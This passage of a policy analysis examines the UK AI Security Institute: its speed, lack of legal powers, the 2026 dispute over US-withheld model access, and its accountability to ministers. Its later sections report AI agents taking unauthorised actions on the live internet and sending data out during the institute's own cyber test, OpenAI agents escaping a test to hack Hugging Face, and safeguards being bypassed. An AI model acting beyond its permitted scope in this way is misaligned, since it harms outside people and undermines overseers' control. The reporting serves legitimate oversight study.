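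The testers also had most of what they needed ready, because they had been building cyber tests since 2023 and had already run The Last Ones on several earlier models. This preparation is a bigger achievement than the six days, and much harder for another government to copy quickly. A new team with the same access to Mythos Preview would probably still have been designing its first test when the institute published.

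Officials had to agree the text of a sensitive report about an American company's model within days, so being in a ministry did not cause a long delay in clearance. But this was an easy case, because the report made Anthropic's model look powerful and gave Kendall a British success to talk about. Its quick publication is weak evidence of how quickly ministers would clear a finding that embarrassed a company they were courting.

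A month later the institute had tested a newer version of the model, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The most reassuring result in the April report was out of date after about four weeks. Jade Leung told the New York Times that the speed of the technology compared with that of governments kept her up at night, and even an unusually fast part of government may be too slow to keep up.

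### Where it loses time

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reported that Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute in September 2026 without explaining why. The interruption that month, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri traced to the White House, lasted 17 days, nearly three times as long as the gap between the Mythos Preview announcement and the institute's findings in April. A company or a foreign government can delay the institute's testing by weeks, however fast its testers work.

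Security vetting can also be slow. The National Audit Office reported in 2023 that ministries took an average of 171 days to complete Developed Vetting, the highest level of clearance, for new recruits. A researcher on a two-year contract who waited that long would be without full access to secrets for nearly a quarter of the contract. Many staff at the institute avoid the wait because their posts don't need this clearance. The chair of the Public Accounts Committee (2024) warned that the civil service risked losing candidates to employers that don't vet them. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, answered in December 2025 that the vetting agency had consistently met its targets since April 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2025). This suggests an improvement, though vetting could still be slow if the targets are generous.

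There is little evidence about government IT and procurement at the institute itself. In November 2026 it was recruiting an engineer for a small in-house team that works on its internal technology, so it doesn't leave all of that work to its ministry. Hogarth hinted in May 2024 that he had overcome bureaucracy, but gave no examples.

The July 2026 reorganisation may have slowed recruitment. On 23 November the careers page listed no open technical roles, a month after the government had promised the institute another £120 million. This is consistent with a delay in hiring, but the institute may instead have filled its posts or been waiting for the budget to confirm the money.

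The tests are also getting harder. The AI Security Institute found that it needed 40 times as much expert effort to get past one model's safeguards as it did for a model released six months earlier. Better safeguards therefore slow the institute's testing unless it hires more people or automates more of the work.

Officials counted 16 models tested in the institute's first year, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026 gave a total of more than 30, so over the next year or more the institute seems to have tested roughly as many again with a much larger team. The two counts may define a model differently, and the later tests were far more demanding. The institute also took about two years of testing to publish its first analysis of trends across models, which is slow if ministers and companies were meant to use it for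 planning.

### Compared with other bodies

The design looks best when the institute is compared with ARIA, the research agency that needed an Act of Parliament. ARIA was established in law 23 months after its formal announcement, while the institute opened just over six months after the taskforce got its funding. But ministers deliberately accepted a slow start for ARIA in exchange for freedoms and protection the institute doesn't have. ARIA also didn't have to be ready for a summit.

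Foreign comparisons are harder to use because the other bodies are organised similarly. The American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a unit of a standards agency within the Commerce Department. The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission and has no separate legal identity. If being a unit inside a larger administration made an organisation fast, all three should have been fast.

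Britain began testing unreleased models by February 2024. In May 2026 the American government announced that several agencies would together test advanced models before release. DeepLearning.AI's *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes this as a sharp change from the government's earlier hands-off policy. But the Americans had already tested models jointly with the British in late 2024, so the gap was well under two years. The Americans lacked money and consistent political support. Their annual budget was about an eighth of the British institute's, which also had longer-term commitments behind it. An opinion column in Mint put the institute's government funding in 2025 at £240 million, presumably to cover several years. But in September 2026 the White House could put its own agencies first in line to test models, regardless of how much Britain spent.

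The difference in speed between the institute and the EU's AI Office mostly reflects their mandates. The European Commission set up the AI Office in January 2024, and the AI Act came into force that August, but the Act postponed the Commission's powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. The office also had to help companies understand those rules and prepare to apply them fairly across 27 countries. The British institute was faster partly because it had less to do. It had no enforcement powers to wait for and no law to interpret, so it could begin testing as soon as a company agreed.

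| Body | Form | What affects its speed |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Unit inside a ministry | Large budget, prime ministers' support, voluntary access |
| ARIA | Statutory body | Needed an Act before it could start |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Unit inside a standards agency | Small budget, changing White House policy, companies close by |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | Legal powers that started late, wider duties |

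### What the form contributed

The institute launched faster because it was set up within DSIT, an existing department that could employ researchers and sign contracts for the taskforce without waiting for a bill or an approved plan for a new agency. This probably saved at least a year compared with setting up a statutory body like ARIA. It saved less time compared with setting up an executive agency, which needs no Act, but the difference is impossible to measure.

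The institute's organisational form doesn't explain how quickly it hired staff or tested models. When Hogarth arrived, DSIT already had roughly 1,500 civil servants working in directorates, and only one of them was a frontier AI researcher. The institute hired faster because Sunak wanted it to, the summit set a deadline, and officials were willing to look for exceptions to the rules. In Downing Street in 2023, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models were among those the government wanted to test. He also released Ilott from his own office to run the taskforce.

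Money became more important later. The ten attempts on The Last Ones could together use up to a billion tokens, and the institute had spent years paying specialists to build and improve the tests. The £100 million and the later annual budget covered both. A unit with the same legal form but less money could have set up quickly and then had very little to test with.

The institute also earned some of its freedom, as when the Civil Service Commission expanded the hiring pilot. Irving noticed the same pattern elsewhere in government, and thought friction had fallen during his time there because officials who saw good results gave the institute more room to do things differently. Both accounts come from people involved in the arrangement, but they agree and fit the contrast between Hogarth's complaints in 2024 and the quick report on Mythos Preview in 2026.

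This kind of freedom depends on particular officials remembering why they granted it, so a change of ministry puts it at risk. A statutory body could keep its freedoms more securely. With the same staff, money and access, a statutory body or an executive agency could probably have tested Mythos Preview just as quickly. But a statutory body would almost certainly not have been set up in time for the Bletchley summit.

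## What authority does it have without legal powers?

The institute could report on Mythos Preview within six days in April 2026 because Anthropic had let the institute's staff use the model. In September Anthropic withheld a later version, Mythos 5.1, and the institute had no legal power to demand access. Any authority it has must come from its agreements with the companies, its technical reputation, or its closeness to the prime minister and the intelligence agencies.

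### No power in law

The institute can't demand a model, inspect a laboratory, delay a release or fine anyone, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could change this. In February 2025 Peter Kyle said that ministers would make the voluntary agreements compulsory, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. The agreements were still voluntary in October 2026. The prospect of a law may have given companies a reason to cooperate, but that reason weakens each year that ministers don't legislate.

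The American testing body is in much the same position. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined the body's testing arrangements, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had updated the memoranda they first agreed in 2024. Both governments therefore have to negotiate access for testing, but they differ in how much trouble they can make for a company that refuses.

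### How voluntary access works

A company first promises the institute access to its model, then usually negotiates an agreement on how it will share the model and how the testers will protect its secrets. Most of the details are private. One published document, the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*, commits DSIT and Anthropic to continue their research with the institute on the capabilities and security risks of AI. The same memorandum also covers the government's plans to use AI in public services.

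The company then gives the institute access to a model, often before release. Sending the model questions may be enough for a basic test, but a serious attempt to break its safeguards needs more access. In an account of its work with Anthropic and OpenAI, the AI Security Institute said both companies gave it "in-depth" access, including internal tools and non-public details of their safeguards. The institute then reports its findings to the company.

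Companies get several things out of this:

- They get skilled attackers who don't work for them, at the government's expense. These testers may find a hole before criminals do.
- They get some benefit from what the intelligence agencies know about real attacks, even though the agencies keep most of the detail secret.
- They can tell customers and politicians that somebody outside the company has tested the model.
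- They have a say in how governments test AI. The Indian Express reported that the voluntary arrangements let the institute contribute to emerging international safety standards, which developers would presumably rather influence early.

None of these benefits outweighs a serious threat from the company's own government, or a release date that leaves no time for testing. A company that already has good internal testers and an American evaluator may also decide that testing by a second government would add little.

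If a company refuses access to a model, the institute can ask again or get ministers to take the matter up. It can test the model after release if the company sells access to the public. It can also ask its American counterpart to share findings, or tell Parliament that it was refused. Telling Parliament embarrasses the company, so the institute can't do it often without making other developers nervous.

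### Reputation and closeness

The institute's reputation makes it harder for companies to refuse testing, because a company that turns away well-regarded testers can seem to have something to hide. In *Britain sets AI safety standards*, CEPA, an American think tank, cited the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the AI Security Institute had done "world-leading work". Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that ten other countries have set up similar organisations, often with British help, and that several of them use Inspect. Reuters reported that, after the Mythos Preview evaluation, the British government planned to work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, and to publish advice on evaluating models at a meeting of the institutes in July.

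The institute's reputation depends on its access to models. Other governments wanted to learn from its Mythos Preview work because it had been able to test that model. If it spent a year testing only publicly available models, university researchers and American non-profits could do much of the same work, and its methods would slowly become outdated as models advanced.

Closeness to government is the hardest of the three to measure. Narayan told Parliament in a written answer in March 2026 that the institute works with what ministers call the national security community. The institute does not have the security agencies' legal powers. The prime minister can call a company's chief executive or another head of government on its behalf, and it needed that kind of help in September.

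### The American request of September 2026

The American government had been tightening control over the newest models since June, when it temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials had found a way round the models' safeguards, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report. Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models from the world market for several weeks. The institute had tested both models by then, a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June.

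The legal basis for the ban was doubtful. Export control experts told Dawn that the export regulations do not control remote access over the internet, which is how users generally reach AI models. Anthropic complied anyway. Later in June, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and its science office asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Constantin concluded in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) that the power to choose who could use new models had passed from the companies to the government.

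The Financial Times reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of how losing access to the newest models would affect the UK. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 only to approved American organisations. The Financial Times reported on 9 September that the institute had not tested the model. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

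Nobody in government would say publicly why. An unnamed British source told the Financial Times that security officials feared the start of a trend, and that some in Whitehall suspected an American request but had no confirmation. Another possible motive is that the institute had recently published an unflattering account of what it called unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5. Anthropic's announcement fits the American explanation better. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access, including to partners abroad.

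De Zoete confirmed the refusal in a letter to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee (quoted in Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). He told Byrne that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. So the institute had not been singled out. No named British official put any other part of the affair in writing at the time.

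On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, a Reuters story, gave Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The request came from the National Cyber Director's office, which had also approached OpenAI in June. The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official began explaining the request with "Because they're American companies" and described it as the policy for every new frontier model.

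That last claim is hard to reconcile with what happened only about three weeks earlier, when the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Either American reviewers had finished with Astra first, or the policy was newer and less consistent than the official suggested.

The timing was painful for Burnham, who had met Trump in New York two days before the Politico story, on a trip to the United Nations where he promoted the institute as a leader in AI safety. Trump called worldwide regulation a "globalist scheme". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg story, reported that a British official, also unnamed, had confirmed Politico's account. The government's public statement neither confirmed nor denied the request, and described Britain as a world leader in AI security that was working closely with the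 US government and both companies.

### Did access come back?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days is the time between Politico's story and a Telegraph report of 11 October that the White House had changed its mind. Nobody has published the dates on which the testers lost and regained access. They had already had no access to Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, a gap of at least 40 days, and there is no public confirmation that the institute has tested that model since.

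Narayan made his statement the next day, Monday 12 October. He confirmed that the institute's scientists were evaluating "the latest generation of models", and named one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Politico had not listed Google among the companies that received the White House's request, so his example does not show that Anthropic or OpenAI had resumed sharing. When reporters asked about access more generally, he said that after conversations with the Americans he was "very confident" the institute would be able to test the newest models. But he also said that a country that relies on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

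The table separates what people put their names to from what they told journalists privately.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| The institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release | De Zoete, in his letter to Byrne |
| The White House asked two companies to withhold new models | Two unnamed sources in Politico; an unnamed British official in Bloomberg |
| The institute lost access more widely | Ministers never confirmed it |
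| The White House reversed its request | The Telegraph's report, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite |
| The institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon | Narayan, on 12 October |
| The institute would be able to test the newest models | Narayan, as an expectation |

If the press accounts are right, neither government used a law in September. The White House made a request, the companies appear to have listened, and British ministers talked to the White House. The American request carried more weight than the institute's because companies knew that the US government, unlike the British one, could stop them selling abroad. In June, Washington had cut off Anthropic's foreign customers on uncertain legal grounds, and the company obeyed.

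On 4 September, before the dispute was public, Chi Onwurah asked the minister in a letter from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient or was considering legal requirements. Her letter followed an incident in July in which OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The American request added a problem she had not raised, since even a company that wants to keep its promise to Britain may have to put its own government first.

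### The letter of 29 November

The institute's second test was of its influence over its own government. On Saturday 28 November Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about their research and the pace of progress. De Zoete and Burnikell's letter is dated the next day. On Monday Burnham quoted the letter to the Liaison Committee, and the institute published it that afternoon at his request.

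The letter's main subject was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one in turn, with little or no human involvement. The Straits Times reported that the directors thought this had "come a lot closer in recent months". The fullest account of their evidence is in a Russian-language article by the business magazine Inc. Russia. The directors drew on three years of the institute's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers, and expected that AI's role in building its own successors could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027.

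According to company figures, Anthropic's Claude models did the main part of the work in 26% of the company's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed AI agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour working days every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic had not yet seen a fully automated process for developing a new model.

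De Zoete and Burnikell argued that partial automation was already risky. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to supervise them. A fault that the supervising systems miss could affect the next generation of models. The directors also warned that companies were using their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and might never release some of them. Governments could therefore find out very late what AI can do.

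That last warning points to a weakness in the institute's method. Pre-deployment testing starts when a company is preparing to release a model. If the company keeps the model in-house and uses it to help build the next one, it may have no reason to call in the testers.

The directors acknowledged that shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress, as could the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Much of the evidence came from the developers' own estimates, so even the institute's warning to the prime minister rested partly on information that companies had chosen to share.

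Burnham used the letter alongside other evidence. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months, and that the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February. He also told MPs that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

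### What Burnham announced with it

The Prime Minister's Office set out four "guardrails" for an international agreement. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should be used for good purposes and kept from bad actors. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these guardrails during Britain's presidency in 2027.

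The announcement gave the institute the new task of publishing proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. According to Inc. Russia, the directors planned draft voluntary standards on monitoring frontier models, being open about automated research, and managing risk. At present, developers decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to their own limits.

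Burnham also announced the new AI cabinet committee. The one clearly compulsory measure in the package was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours and fine those that cut corners. The bill is aimed mainly at organisations that might suffer an attack, including data centres, energy companies and water companies. Burnham asked the AI developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's evaluations.

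Burnham's conversations with the institute probably shaped the policy, with the letter giving him something authoritative to quote. He had been talking to the institute for days, and a plan for a G20 presidency takes longer than a weekend to prepare, so the letter can't have produced all this overnight. This is considerable influence for a directorate with no statutory standing.

### Does influence replace powers?

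In both cases the institute's closeness to ministers got results that a British law might not have. Parliament can't legislate for the White House, but a minister could raise the matter in Washington, and the Americans reportedly changed their minds after such conversations. In November a prime minister put the institute's main concern at the top of his international agenda.

Influencing a prime minister helps the institute only to the extent that he can influence the companies. After his warning to MPs, Burnham was still asking Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman for help. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, complained to ITPro that Britain "shouldn't need their permission", and thought it should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Persuasion did not get the institute into a laboratory that wanted to keep it out, though compulsory powers might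 not work either.

The November letter was also easy for Burnham to welcome. He was looking for a subject for Britain's G20 presidency, his welfare ministry had just suffered a cyberattack, and Amodei had already called publicly for governments to slow the pace of AI. The directors' conclusions supported what Burnham wanted to do. A warning that his own plans for AI in public services were moving too fast would have been a harder test of their authority, because he could have thanked them and done nothing.

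So the institute's influence depends on having a prime minister whose interest in AI is in line with its findings. In September, its access also depended on the goodwill of Trump, whom it has no way to brief.

### Would a different legal form have helped?

If Parliament had made the institute a statutory body but given it no power to demand models, Anthropic would still have refused its request for Mythos 5.1 in September. The model was for American organisations only, and the reported White House request was about nationality, so a British body would have been excluded whatever its legal form. British ministers would still have had to negotiate, perhaps with slightly less urgency for a body they did not run.

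If an Act had required the institute to publish a list of the models it had tested and the companies that had refused, the public might have learned more without relying on leaks. But the minister can already order a directorate to publish the same list, and companies might be warier of signing agreements if they knew their refusals would be published.

Legal form would have mattered more in November, though it would have affected the publication of the warning rather than its content. A statutory institute with a duty to report, like the OBR, could have published without Burnham's request. Its directors would still have relied on OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures, and might have had fewer conversations with Downing Street beforehand. With this prime minister, in that week, the directorate probably got a wider hearing than an independent body would have. Under a less interested prime minister,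 an independent body's warning would at least have been public.

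## To whom does it answer?

Burnham was using a minister's ordinary authority over officials when he asked the institute to publish its letter in November. Researchers answer to team leaders, team leaders to the director, and the director to a more senior official in the ministry. The accounting officer answers to Parliament for the institute's spending, and a minister answers for everything it does. What MPs learn therefore depends largely on what a minister tells them or lets officials tell them.

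### The officials in the chain

Until July 2026 the institute's director reported to Oliver Ilott at DSIT. The government did not name an equivalent when it moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. The best clue to who the director answers to now is the witness list for a hearing on 13 October, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, appeared with Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, and a director general from the business ministry. A permanent secretary is normally the ministry's accounting officer, so Little probably answers for the institute's spending.

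If a minister wants to spend money improperly or wastefully, the accounting officer can refuse to go ahead without a written order, called a ministerial direction, which the government normally publishes. If a minister tells the director to hold back a finding, the director has no similar right to demand a written order that Parliament can see.

| Who | Answers to | Examples of what has come out |
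|---|---|---|
| Staff | The director | Research papers, model evaluations, the August 2026 incident report |
| Director | A senior Cabinet Office official | A letter to a committee chair about Mythos 5.1; evidence to MPs in October 2026 |
| Accounting officer | Parliament, for spending | The ministry's annual report and accounts; letters to the Public Accounts Committee |
| Minister for AI | The prime minister and Parliament | Written answers, written statements, committee evidence |

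### What reaches Parliament

According to DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026, the institute had tested more than 30 models in total. MPs can tell from that number how busy it was, but not what its tests found. At £66 million a year, the institute was also a small item for a ministry that funded UK Research and Innovation's £9.22 billion budget. The reorganisation then interrupted the chain of accountability. DSIT's permanent secretary wrote to MPs about the use of AI in government on 14 July 2026, but Burnham had abolished the ministry by the time the Public Accounts Committee published the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) on 3 September.

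MPs can also put written questions to the minister. Ministers answered three questions touching on the institute in eight to thirteen days, which is quick, but they often didn't begin by addressing the question. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, opened with AI's economic benefits and the view that existing regulators should oversee most systems. In January 2026 another MP asked how the government could delay or block a model that the institute thought might help people make weapons of mass destruction. Narayan began his reply with the government's optimism about what AI would do for British people. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment among ten gaps in Britain's protections.

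Ministers also point to the institute when answering other questions. When an MP asked in February 2026 how ministries were preparing together for a loss of control over AI, Narayan cited the institute's research. In evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, the AI minister said that the institute complements the regulators and often talks to Ofcom, the communications regulator. In exchanges like these, ministers use the institute to show that the government is doing something, and nobody asks how well it does its job.

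Select committees, the groups of MPs who examine ministries' work, can press harder. On 8 July 2026 Narayan and two other ministers gave evidence for the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). That month the committee also asked to meet the institute. The institute took almost two months to confirm a meeting, then proposed a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that Parliament did not expect public institutions to work with it in this way, and sent Narayan a copy. The institute had lost its ministry and changed its director in the meantime, which probably explains some of the delay. Narayan (2026) himself answered a letter from Byrne about AI regulation within a week, but committed only to keeping all options under consideration.

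Under the Osmotherly Rules, which are Cabinet Office guidance, civil servants give evidence on behalf of their ministers and do not reveal the advice they have given them, so the director does not speak for himself at a hearing. Former officials have more freedom, but Geoffrey Irving, who was running a research organisation by the time he was a witness at the October hearing, still had a duty to protect official information. The committee also questioned Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta about how they work with the institute, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The institute was on the next panel, so MPs could compare its account with the companies' the same afternoon.

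It is not obvious which committee should oversee the institute. Byrne's committee examines the business department, but the institute is in the Cabinet Office, which normally answers to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee. Chi Onwurah's science committee followed the institute when it was in DSIT. Byrne can call Narayan because Narayan is also a minister in the business department. If the next AI minister sits only in the Cabinet Office, Byrne's committee will have a weaker claim to oversee the institute.

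The public can request information about the institute under the Freedom of Information Act. DSIT answered a request about the cost of the institute's San Francisco event, and it took another request to get the full list of Matt Clifford's interests, which DSIT had refused to publish. An exemption for government departments lets a ministry withhold information about how it forms policy. A statutory body outside the ministry couldn't use that exemption, but it could still refuse requests on grounds such as commercial interests or national security.

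### What a statutory body would owe

The institute is a directorate within a ministry, so it doesn't need the framework document that an arm's-length body normally has with its ministry. If a new minister takes a closer interest in the institute's reports than the last one did, that breaks no agreement, and MPs have no document to check the minister's conduct against.

Most arm's-length bodies also publish their own audited accounts. The institute's spending goes into the accounts of its ministry, DSIT, and the National Audit Office audits those accounts as a whole. The Civil Service Commission's recruitment audit likewise gave one rating to the whole of DSIT. This combined reporting is one reason why the institute's staff numbers and its share of the money promised in autumn 2026 are hard to establish, since separate annual accounts would normally show both.

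No Act requires the institute to report to anyone, but the taskforce and the institute published four progress reports between September 2023 and May 2024 and a review of the first year that November. They chose the dates and subjects, and they or their ministers could stop the reports at any time. By contrast, the law requires the Office for Budget Responsibility to publish forecasts even when the news is bad.

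The closest thing the institute has to a right to publish is DSIT's promise in the founding paper that the institute would "appropriately share its findings". Officials wrote that paper and ministers presented it to Parliament, but it doesn't bind later ministers, and Peter Kyle changed part of it in 2025.

### The change of name

On 14 February 2025, while MPs were on their February break, Kyle announced in Munich that the AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute. He told the Commons in a written statement on 24 February, the day it returned (Kyle, 2025). MPs had no vote on the change.

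When Kyle renamed the institute, he also dropped bias, one of the first subjects the founding paper had set for testing. He announced a new team to study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology (DSIT) press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. DSIT expected the renamed institute to boost public confidence in AI and so encourage people to use it, which is close to the promotional work that the government had kept out of the institute in 2023. The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests.

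Kyle nevertheless insisted that the institute's work "won't change". That can't have been literally true, because the institute was getting a new team, though many researchers may have noticed little difference. AI Now, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, was more worried about the defence partnership. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* described the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards military and security uses of frontier AI, which the group considers risky.

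Kyle's defenders could reply that this was democracy working normally. An elected minister decided what a publicly funded team should study, announced it under his own name and could face questions about it. Other public bodies already enforce discrimination law. If an Act had listed bias among the institute's duties, Kyle would have had to ask Parliament to remove it. He would probably have won, given Labour's large majority, but only after explaining the removal in a debate.

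This is the clearest public example of a minister using his control over the institute's work. Kyle could decide which subjects the institute would study, so he did not need to interfere with a result. This kind of control leaves little evidence, because if the institute doesn't test for bias, there will be no report on bias for anyone to request, leak or suppress.

### How a finding gets out

Under the Civil Service Code, officials may not publish without authority, and the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes some disclosures about security and defence a crime. The institute therefore probably sends its findings, except for routine papers, to senior officials and ministers before publishing them.

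The institute has become more willing to name the models it tests. In its first published tests, in May 2024, it identified five models by colours. In 2026 it named Mythos Preview in April and two more models in August. Narayan publicly endorsed its Frontier AI Trends Report, which drew on two years of testing. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the institute avoided policy recommendations and offered the report as data for decision-makers. That fits usual practice in the civil service, where officials can publish facts but give advice in private. The institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but this doesn't embarrass any one company much, because they all share the fault.

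Companies hear the institute's findings before the public does, and would normally want to check a draft for trade secrets. Any further rights they have depend on their agreements with the institute, which are mostly private. The Freedom of Information Act also protects them by exempting information that a public authority has received in confidence, so a journalist is unlikely to get what a company told the testers about its safeguards. To withhold the institute's own test results, the ministry would probably have to argue that releasing them would harm commercial interests or security.

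A company can make the institute careful without a formal veto, because it can withhold its next model. De Zoete's letter to Byrne about Mythos 5.1 shows the effect on the institute's tone. He confirmed the refusal but also mentioned the institute's "daily conversation" with the company and its long-standing testing arrangements, as quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He was answering an MP, but he must have known that Anthropic would read the letter too.

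### The tests that went wrong

In the summer of 2026 the AI Security Institute had to report on itself. During a cybersecurity test, AI agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks without supervision) took unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. The institute ran the test 122 times and counted 19 such actions, in ten of the runs. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems, declared a security incident and contained it within about an hour of the discovery.

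The agents had been active for longer than that hour. In *Incident Report*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2026) quoted the institute's technical paper, which dated the activity from 25 to 28 July. It could therefore have gone on for days before anyone noticed. According to the paper, the attempts failed and the institute knew of no harm to anyone.

Burnham abolished DSIT on 21 July, and the interim director was about to hand over to de Zoete. In early August The Indian Express still described the institute as part of DSIT. An outsider would have struggled to find out which minister was responsible for the institute.

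The institute published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. It attributed most of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the rest to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Noqta, a technology website, reported that OpenAI published its own account the same day. If so, the institute must have told the company beforehand. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reported that the incident led the institute to change how it runs its tests.

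Narayan defended the institute, telling The Indian Express that "AISI caught it and stopped it quickly" and that finding behaviour like this was exactly what the institute was for. "Quickly" is a fair description of the time from the discovery, but a generous one if he was counting from the first unauthorised action. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that he also defended voluntary testing without ruling out a law.

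MPs got their explanation on 7 September, nearly six weeks after the discovery, partly because Parliament doesn't normally sit in August. In the written statement *Artificial intelligence update* (HCWS314), Narayan (2026) covered the institute's incident together with those at OpenAI and Anthropic. He said that all had happened in testing or development, and that the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. He also said that existing good practice recommended by the National Cyber Security Centre, along with thorough monitoring, would "almost certainly" have prevented all the incidents. This implies that the government's own testers had not taken all the precautions the government recommends to others, though Narayan did not say so.

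The institute had stopped the relevant work, investigated itself and published the results. Narayan did not mention an outside investigation. He promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of tests and stronger barriers around the agents, with advice from the Centre. He left out the number of actions, the dates and the names of the models, though MPs could find them in the institute's report. He also said the institute would give evidence to the government's review of its cybersecurity rules after the incidents. The institute's experience is useful, but it will be helping to draw lessons from its own mistake.

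A written statement goes into the official record without a debate, so MPs could not question him about it on the spot. Parliament's first questions that month were mostly about incidents outside the institute. On 4 September, Onwurah wrote on behalf of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to ask about OpenAI's agents, but did not mention what had happened at the institute a few weeks before.

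The disclosure is good evidence that the institute will publish something embarrassing and that ministers will allow it. It is weaker evidence that they would do the same with findings that are easier to hide. The agents had acted against people outside the institute, and at least two companies' models were involved, so the story could have come out anyway. No AI law required the institute to disclose the incident, and the government's later plans may not change that. In October Narayan promised to look at how organisations report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats* that any duty might fall only on operators of essential services who suffer an attack, not on AI companies.

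### Is a minister's answer worth more than an agency's?

Supporters of the present arrangement can point out that a minister has the power to fix what went wrong. When MPs ask about an independent agency, the minister and the agency's head can each refer them to the other. Narayan could not do that in September. In one statement he could commit the institute to tighter controls and promise to work with the security minister on the wider rules, whereas an agency's chief executive could have spoken only for the agency. Ministers also have to keep the confidence of Parliament, which few agency heads think about.

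The Institute's accountability depends on a minister with the time and rank to pay attention. Burnham told MPs in November that he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister to the cabinet, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He was glad he had, but the next prime minister may not see the need. A junior minister with many other responsibilities would give less thorough answers.

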